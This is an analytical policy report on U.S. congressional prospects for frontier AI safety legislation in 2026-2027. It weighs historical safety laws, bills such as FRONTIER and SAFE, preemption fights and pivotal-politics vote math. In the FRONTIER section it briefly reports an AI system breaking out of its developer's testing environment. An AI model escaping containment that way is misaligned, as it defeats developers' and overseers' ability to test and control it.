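In the final negotiations, the Senate gave up only one significant provision, which would have let the Labor Department close a plant in cases of imminent danger. It was the part of the bill most like a law requiring approval for AI.

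### Public alarm, crises and patience

The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments without a dissenting vote, even though the carmakers never accepted them. The bill required cars built from 1975 to emit 90 percent less pollution than the 1970 standards allowed. According to a newspaper article that Senator Edmund Muskie put into the Congressional Record (1970), the industry said it could not meet the deadline, and the committee was not sure that carmakers could either. Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, argued that companies would not make their greatest effort without a fixed standard. The bill allowed carmakers a one-year extension if they could show that compliance was impossible.

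Revesz and Lienke, in *Nixon's "environmental bandwagon"*, cite polls in which the share of Americans who considered air pollution a serious or somewhat serious problem rose from 28 percent in 1965 to 69 percent in 1970. Even Robert Griffin of Michigan, a reliable ally of the car companies, voted for the 1970 clean air bill after what Time (1970) called "only nominal protest". But the existing law was also about to expire, so Congress had to pass some clean air bill that year.

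Financial scandal and collapse produced the two fastest safety laws. George W. Bush preferred a mild House bill on corporate accounting until WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated billions of dollars in expenses. He signed the tougher Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. Dodd-Frank followed the 2008 banking crisis. It is the only safety law in the table that passed against strong opposition from the minority party. It needed unified government, and even then it received exactly 60 votes in the Senate, the number required to end a filibuster.

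Without a crisis, the 1990 air amendments and the 2016 chemicals law each took about a decade to pass. Both advanced after their sponsors made large concessions. In the 1990 House debate, for example, Henry Waxman, the clean air bill's chief backer, dropped a requirement that carmakers build a million alternative-fuel cars a year. He settled for a pilot program of up to 300,000 in the Los Angeles area, the Bangor Daily News reported. Chemical companies came to support a new federal law partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own. How far the federal law would override state rules was one of the last disputes Congress resolved.

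### Why some digital bills passed

All four digital laws are narrow. FOSTA made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. The TikTok law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Take It Down Act deals only with non-consensual intimate images. The GENIUS Act sets reserve rules for stablecoins, which are digital money pegged to the dollar. The failed bills would have regulated much more of how technology companies design their products and make money.

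Most of the four also had industry support. Crypto companies wanted the GENIUS Act because federal rules would make their product more respectable, and large platforms backed the Take It Down Act. The main internet trade group dropped its opposition to FOSTA after Congress revised the text. TikTok fought its law and lost, but it was a single foreign-owned company facing national security arguments, and the measure was part of a package with aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that congressional leaders badly wanted to pass. Congress would find it harder to isolate American AI developers in this way.

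Privacy bills have failed mainly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, known as preemption, and whether individuals can sue companies themselves or must leave enforcement to officials. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill 53–2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak. The bill never reached the House floor. Cantwell negotiated another bill in 2024, but it collapsed when House Republican leaders opposed it.

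The 2026 version is a Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would override related laws in the 22 states with their own privacy statutes and would not let individuals sue. Republicans said companies needed one national rule. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, called the preemption "sweeping". The bill got a subcommittee hearing in June, but there is still no comprehensive federal privacy law.

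The Kids Online Safety Act has come closer to becoming law. It would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and it expired that winter.

In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, which requires platforms only to have "reasonable policies" against a list of harms. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) gives the vote as 267–117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. To reach two-thirds, Pallone had persuaded the Republican chairman to change the bill's preemption clause so that it set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum.

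Despite that concession, Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the Senate bill, declared the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's own version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). In September a House subcommittee advanced another proposal, on parental consent (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). The original bill was still in "perpetual limbo" in early November, according to the technology journalist Casey Newton in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026). If the two chambers don't agree on a text by January 3, the bill will expire for the third time.

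Private lawsuits complicated this bill too. Tech Oversight's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026) accused Meta of seeking language that would block families and school districts from suing. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large platforms, so this is one side's account. But with thousands of suits pending, Meta had an obvious reason to want such a clause, as trial lawyers did to oppose it.

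The split on children's safety also cuts across party lines. Pallone negotiated the House bill and Cantwell opposed it, just as they had disagreed over privacy in 2022. They are the senior Democrats on the two committees most likely to handle a frontier AI bill.

### Whether AI will repeat the social media story

Newton argues that Congress could repeat with AI the mistakes it made with social media. Starting in 2018, Congress spent about four years questioning executives, hearing from whistleblowers and writing antitrust bills. By Newton's account, the only result was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. Juries and state attorneys general did more than Congress, and their actions included a settlement with Meta worth roughly $17 billion.

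This account is slightly too bleak because it leaves out FOSTA and the Take It Down Act. But neither law addresses the recommendation systems and data collection that Congress spent most of those hearings on.

Newton blames the lack of a coherent goal. Members of Congress treated social media as one problem, when bullying, privacy, scams, propaganda and addictive design each needed a different solution. The same confusion could easily arise with AI, because voters angry about data centers, parents worried about chatbots and researchers worried about bioweapons want different laws. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes two further mistakes Newton warned against. Democrats may have no fallback plan for a filibuster, a veto or an industry push for preemption, and the groups that want action rarely talk to one another.

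Part of this pattern has already recurred with AI. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Janet Haven (2026), who runs the research institute Data & Society, recalls that Senate leaders held a series of AI forums with company executives and researchers in 2023. Haven took part in the forum on catastrophic risk. The forums led to a 2024 "roadmap" that asked committees to consider various concerns, but no law followed.

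Both writers think AI might still turn out differently. Newton points to higher stakes and faster technical progress, which leave Congress less time to argue. Haven points to the breadth of public opposition. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That result recalls the polls before the 1970 Clean Air Act, but the question combined AI with data centers. A voter who objects to a nearby data center may have no view on safety testing, and a member of Congress could satisfy that voter with a law about electricity prices.

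The difference in subject matter is a better reason to expect a different outcome. A frontier AI law could cover only a handful of companies, whereas a children's safety law reaches a large part of the internet. An AI law would also regulate speech less directly. Free speech groups attacked the House children's bill on First Amendment grounds. A duty to test whether a model can help build a weapon would probably draw fewer such objections, though developers might still challenge rules about what they must publish.

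Support from AI companies is weaker evidence. Newton notes that the industry has called for "real guardrails". But Mark Zuckerberg also asked for new internet rules in 2019, and Meta later fought many of the specific bills. Haven warns that lobbyists are skilled at presenting weak rules as a reasonable compromise. The Chamber of Commerce did much the same in 1969, but the congressional committees were strong enough to get more than it offered.

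The catastrophes that frontier AI bills aim to prevent have not happened, so AI safety advocates also have to ask members of Congress to act on a forecast. Campaigners for the job safety law, by contrast, could cite thousands of deaths a year, and those for the children's bill can bring bereaved parents to the Capitol.

### How famous successes distort the rate

The safety class can't give a success rate because all six cases were chosen from laws that passed. Counting by Congress helps a little, because it includes the years when each campaign was failing. The six laws were before 17 Congresses in total, which gives a rate of 6 in 17, or 35 percent per Congress. But this still omits every campaign that never succeeded. Adding just three failed campaigns that lasted three Congresses each would lower the rate to 6 in 26, or 23 percent.

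The digital class, which does include failures, has 4 successes in 17, or 24 percent. If the Kids Online Safety Act passed before January 3, this would rise to 5 in 17. The class is also incomplete. It omits the INFORM Consumers Act, which makes online marketplaces verify their busiest sellers and passed inside a spending bill in December 2022 with little public notice. It also omits the EARN IT Act, on child abuse material, which cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee more than once but never became law.

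The success rate depends even more on what counts as an attempt than on these omissions. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. Counting each as a separate attempt would push the success rate close to zero, but many overlap, and members introduce some mainly to make a point. Counting one campaign per Congress better fits the question of whether Congress will pass any binding AI law.

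Famous cases also give a misleading picture of divided government. Congress passed the first federal limits on car exhaust in 1965, less than ten months after Muskie introduced the bill, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The Johnson administration had at first called the controls premature. Further clean air amendments passed the Senate 73–7 in 1977, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 190*. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress both times. Adding these two laws would lower the share of safety laws passed under divided government from five in six to five in eight.

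A starting rate of 20 to 25 percent per Congress is therefore reasonable for a prominent campaign to regulate an industry. This rate already reflects many years of divided government, so applying the full multiplier of 0.6 to 0.9 would count the same obstacle twice. Using it also treats AI as an average case, but the three broad digital campaigns failed in all ten of their attempts. A common correction for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives a rate of 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. However, the ten attempts amount to fewer than ten independent trials, because the same people were trying to pass nearly the same bill.

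The narrow digital campaigns succeeded in 4 of 7 attempts. That 57 percent is too high an estimate for AI, because the four successes were included in the table because they were known to have passed. Calling a campaign "narrow" is also partly a judgment made in hindsight, since sponsors often cut a bill down to pass it. A reporting law for a few large developers would start out narrower than the privacy bills, but it would be much more like those bills if Congress combined it with rules on chatbots, data centers and jobs.

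## The frontier AI bills of 2026 and who supports them

By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted at least half a dozen bills on frontier AI. Over six months, the leading proposals became much stricter, stopped overriding stronger state laws, and lost most of their Republican sponsors.

### The House draft of June

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. On June 4 they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, to get comments before formally introducing a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them.

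The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people used them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Federal duties would have replaced the state ones, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce them.

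The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to block state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

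### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It divides developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
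- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

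FRONTIER would require the few largest developers to have their models tested by a private evaluator, while other developers would only have to report. The evaluator would have a bigger job than the compliance auditor that Illinois requires. It would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to calculate this. The bill leaves evaluators to propose their own tests and metrics when they apply for a license, which they can lose if models they approved turn out to be too risky.

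A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the bottom tier, so a lab that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would stay there. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt models that no longer seemed dangerous but could not extend the rules to a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply.

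If an evaluator concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can order a suspension of the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day. But the bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks earlier, the government had used an export-control directive to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, so developers had reason to welcome that limit.

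The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. It would bar states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which covers the main parts of the three state laws. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower clause in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it risky to displace existing state laws with federal duties that might not survive review. It also notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee who reported a danger to the government could still lose their job.

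Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week as a reason to support the bill. Subramanyam admitted the bill was imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire on January 3.

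### The Senate talks of September

Three senators tried to write their own version: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to try to prevent catastrophes when designing their products. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

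The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

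The talks are still the best sign that Republican leaders might accept a strong federal power in exchange for preemption, but they are weak evidence. The details came from anonymous aides and a lobbyist, and the negotiators never published a text and had not settled how much power the government would have. Trump also still opposed regulation at the time, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

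Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dates from 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

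### The stricter bills after the election

Trahan revised FRONTIER in November. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that the July requirements had once felt like the best available from a Republican Congress, but were "table stakes" after the election. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest labs and require developers to report near misses. The government could order a developer to fix specific problems, or pause its models if it failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new bill.

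The SAFE AI Act comes from Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

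SAFE goes further than the competing bills on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It would let CAISI, the federal office that now tests models under voluntary agreements, limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

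Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his release on Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, although private evaluators would do the testing. This approval requirement goes considerably further than the independent monitors inside companies that Schiff favored in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

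The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has very little chance of becoming law under Trump, but a Republican backs a milder version of the same idea, SAFE's limits on growth in capabilities.

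The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point without firm details.

| | June draft | FRONTIER, July | Senate draft, September | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Frontier models, mainly from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | The most capable | Frontier models, with most duties on the largest labs | Frontier models | Advanced models |
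| Regulator | – | New Commerce office | Undecided | New Commerce office | New Commerce office, with CAISI | New Commerce office |
| Testing | Audits | Audits, plus private evaluators for the largest | Disputed | Private evaluators inside the largest labs | Government evaluators inside companies | Private evaluators |
| Power to block | – | Only if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, with appeal to the courts | Pause if a developer fails to reduce risk | Yes | Approval needed before release |
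| Penalties and liability | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, $10 million for defying an emergency order | Duty of care | – | Civil penalties, liability for harm to others | – |
| State laws | Overrides rules on development for three years | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overrides | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand |
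| Main duties start | – | After one year | – | – | After 18 months | – |
| Sponsors | 3 R, 3 D | 3 R, 3 D | 2 R, 1 D (negotiators) | D | 1 R, 2 D | D |
| Strength | Reporting | Testing | Approval | Testing | Approval | Approval |

In the last row, a bill counts as an approval law if officials could keep a model off the market because they judged it unsafe. A power to act only in an emergency, or only after a developer has failed to fix a problem, counts as an addition to a testing law. Under a looser definition, both versions of FRONTIER would be approval laws. The distinction matters for a forecast because a compromise seems much more likely to include an emergency power than a license for every new model. Even an emergency power may be dropped, as the power to close dangerous plants was in the 1970 negotiations over job safety.

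SAFE's late start is a weakness not reflected in the strength row. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, but if SAFE became law in July 2027, most of its other duties would begin in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. The next administration would therefore enforce rules prepared under Trump.

SAFE and MONITOR appeared a month before the end of the current Congress, so both are opening proposals for the next one. If Democrats follow the pattern that Curry and Lee found and drop the most controversial parts, a law passed in 2027 or 2028 would probably look more like FRONTIER than like either December bill.

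Some members have narrower bills that might be easier to pass. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. It would count as a binding statute if it were enforceable, though it would not address most questions about testing. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would not count by itself, because that instruction binds only the government.

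### Preemption as the main bargain

Preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer in exchange for binding duties. Many companies want to avoid a different set of rules in each state, and Trump officials have sought preemption to help innovation, according to the Washington Examiner. Democrats don't need a deal urgently, because the three state laws stand if Congress does nothing.

Those three laws are so similar that replacing them with a federal law would save developers little. Developers would benefit more from protection against future state laws. California will soon certify independent evaluators, and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, according to Trahan. Each stricter state law gives developers a better reason to accept federal duties in return for a single national rule, as state chemical restrictions did for manufacturers before the 2016 chemicals law.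 Stricter state laws also give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to replace them.

| Treatment of state laws | Who it attracts | Who it puts off |
|---|---|---|
| Broad override (June draft) | Obernolte, many developers, Trump officials | House Democratic Commission on AI, safety groups, conservatives such as Roy |
| Override limited to catastrophic-risk rules (FRONTIER in July) | Obernolte, some auditing advocates | Groups that want states free to go further, and probably Frank Pallone |
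| Federal floor (revised FRONTIER, SAFE, MONITOR) | Maloy, safety groups, probably most Democrats | Developers, probably Republican leaders, and Obernolte so far |

With 56 Democrats in the Senate, cloture takes four Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who votes no. A federal floor that kept every Democrat would need only four Republicans, but they would have to vote against what most of the industry and the White House want. An override that lost 15 Democrats would need 19 Republicans, though if Trump endorsed it, they might be easier to find than the four.

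A coalition of 30 senators from each party could therefore, in theory, pass a bill that overrode state laws. But Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor, and they are unlikely to bring up a bill that nearly half their senators oppose. Nancy Pelosi's objection to preemption helped keep the 2022 privacy bill off the House floor.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The vote shows that preemption alone is very unpopular, but the ban offered almost nothing in return, so a senator who voted against it might still accept narrower preemption paired with mandatory testing.

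A federal law could also fall between a floor and a ceiling. The June draft's override expired after three years, and July's covered only a few subjects. Congress could instead let a company follow the federal rule in place of a state one only when the federal rule is at least as strict, which is roughly how Illinois treats audits. The House passed its children's safety package with a floor, which suggests that some Republicans would accept one. But the Senate hasn't accepted that package, and it regulates a different group of companies from the frontier developers.

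### What the Democrats want

Democrats agree that Congress should do something about AI but disagree on most of the details. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes at least four camps. Progressives around Sanders want moratoriums and worker protections. Business-friendly Democrats prefer softer versions, such as pacing advanced AI instead of banning it. A third group would start with widely popular measures, such as making the states' disclosure rules national. A fourth has adopted the priorities of AI safety groups, including independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

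These camps overlap. Jacobs, for example, sponsors both SAFE and, with Casar, a tax plan to protect workers from AI. The new Democratic members also range from a moderate religious candidate who won in Kansas to a progressive, Abdul El-Sayed, who won elsewhere. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues that there was "no plan", only "various tribes warring in the dark".

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has sought a middle position. He wants to compete with China while regulating frontier models the way the government regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). In a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the contenders for majority leader, he asked for a plan from the first day of the new Congress, supported third-party evaluation, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement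 (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). A moderate's willingness to raise such a ban shows how far Democrats have moved since June.

A House Democrat released a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Disagreement over private lawsuits helped defeat the privacy bills, so adding a right to sue to a frontier bill could lose Republican votes even if both sides agreed on preemption.

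Safety and consumer groups set out their minimum terms in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that lets states go further. SAFE appears to meet all three terms. The revised FRONTIER does not meet the first because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it has no binding federal safety standards. The signers range from Public Citizen, on the left, to the Institute for Family Studies, which is popular with conservatives. But they could split over a compromise, for example if Democrats offered to give up the federal floor in return for mandatory testing.

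### Which Republicans want rules

Republican supporters of AI rules disagree about whether federal law should preempt state laws. Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin backed a national standard that would override some state laws. Maloy supports SAFE partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Roy objects to preemption but would not necessarily vote for federal duties. Republican opponents of preemption include some who want strict AI rules and others who only want Washington to leave their states alone.

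Hashim and colleagues report that Moran has argued Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. More Republicans may take that position as 2028 approaches. For now, five House Republicans are named on the main bills and the Kill Switch Act, while a veto override would take about thirty. Three Republican senators have shown some interest, though two of the three wanted preemption in return. Hawley has sponsored a testing bill, and Thune and Cruz have negotiated over a stronger one.

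### What the developers want

The leading developers support federal regulation in general, and some have proposed detailed versions. In October Anthropic confirmed that it had circulated a draft bill on Capitol Hill. Under the draft, independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would examine companies and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

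Safety advocates were unimpressed by Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The argument about stopping releases partly applies to FRONTIER too, since its July version also replaced the government's other means of acting against an imminent catastrophe. Whether that is a loss depends on how a president would use those means. Developers want predictable rules, while some safety advocates would rather keep a crude power than accept a narrow one.

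OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations, transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. Congress would face the same problem. FRONTIER's 180-day deadline for officials to write rules for licensing evaluators looks optimistic. The lack of reliable tests is also a reasonable excuse for SAFE's 18-month wait.

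Company employees have gone further than some of their employers' lobbyists. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement didn't endorse a particular bill, so a senator can learn less from it about what the industry would accept than from Anthropic's draft.

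### Campaign money

Two rival networks of political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, entered the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, whose early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favor light national rules. Public First, which ARI president Brad Carson co-founded with former Republican congressman Chris Stewart of Utah, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

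A third group, Innovation Council Action, is closer to the White House. Irwin and colleagues reported that its directors include executives from the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, and a consultant who appears to manage Vice President JD Vance's donor relations.

Both of the larger networks have supported candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory wasn't a clear win for either. The local ballot measures gave a clearer result, with voters siding against unrestricted data center construction in 40 of 41 places, according to Irwin and colleagues. Trahan concludes that candidates who promised AI rules won, but many of them were Democrats in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. The results probably made members of Congress less afraid to support regulation, but they can't show how many votes the issue moved or whether members will feel the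 same after another round of advertising. Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed the midterm total.

### Which committee would write the law

Trahan and Obernolte sit on the House subcommittee that handles much of technology policy, but neither has a leadership role on the full Energy and Commerce Committee, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes. Pallone, the full committee's likely chair, has resisted preemption in the privacy and children's bills, so the July version of FRONTIER would probably not pass the committee unchanged. The House also referred the bill to the Science Committee, so its supporters would have to satisfy that committee's chair too.

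The Senate is less settled. On September 29 Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Hickenlooper proposed a similar panel in the November letter, with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. The next day, Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected to a select committee, so the dispute does not follow party lines.

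Whether a new panel would help depends on its powers. Many select committees can hold hearings and write reports but cannot send a bill to the floor. Such a panel would draw attention to AI, as the Senate's 2023 forums did, but Commerce and other committees would still decide what to pass. A panel that could write legislation would take work from established chairs, who would have good reason to resist it. Hickenlooper described the committee as a complement to the existing ones, which suggests that it would not write legislation.

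That would leave Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of Commerce, with the most influence over a Senate bill. Under her October 7 framework, federal experts would set safety standards, and a covered model could not be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This is stricter than either version of FRONTIER, and Cantwell's record on privacy suggests that she would hold out for strong enforcement. Cruz, who blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board, could be negotiating with her as the committee's senior Republican.

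## The sixty-vote threshold in the Senate

If a frontier AI bill gets out of committee in 2027, it will need the support of at least four Republican senators to reach a final vote, plus one more for every Democrat who opposes it. That support depends on how strict a law those Republicans would accept and whether Democratic leaders would bring such a law to the floor. Each condition is central to a well-known theory of Congress.

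### Krehbiel's pivots

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, set out the first theory in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). The theory leaves out parties. In it, each legislator has a favorite policy on a line and votes for whichever of two options is closer to it. A bill replaces existing policy only if it can win a majority, survive a filibuster, and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

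For AI, the line could run from 0, meaning no duties on developers, to 100, meaning government approval of every frontier model. This example ranks the 100 senators from most to least keen on rules and assumes for now that all 56 Democrats come before all 44 Republicans. The median falls between the 50th and 51st senators, both Democrats, and a simple majority would choose a policy close to what those two prefer. The filibuster pivot is the 60th senator, the fourth Republican, who supplies the last vote needed for cloture. The veto pivot is the 67th senator, the eleventh Republican, who supplies the last vote needed to override a veto.

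A senator whose favorite policy is x will accept a stricter law b in place of existing policy q as long as

b ≤ 2x − q

because up to that point the new law is at least as close to x as the old one. Suppose the median's favorite is 60, the fourth Republican's is 20, the eleventh Republican's is 5, and existing policy is 0. (These numbers are invented.) The fourth Republican would vote for any law up to 40, and the eleventh for any law up to 10. The table shows the strictest law that could pass, depending on what the president wants. It ignores the House, where an override would also need two-thirds.

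| President's favorite policy | With the filibuster | Without it | Who sets the limit under the sixty-vote rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Eleventh Republican, by override |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | The president |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | Fourth Republican |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | Fourth Republican |

The last two rows could represent a Republican president who is open to some regulation and a Democrat who wants a lot of it. Under the sixty-vote rule, both get the same law.

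### Why divided control predicts little in this model

The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can replace. If senators are ranked from most to least supportive of strict AI rules and the president opposes such rules, a stricter law needs the support of the 67th senator to override a veto. The president would sign a looser law, but it would still need 60 votes. Those votes would come from the other end of the ranking, so the 41st senator would cast the last one needed. Any existing policy that falls between the ones these two senators prefer therefore stays in place.

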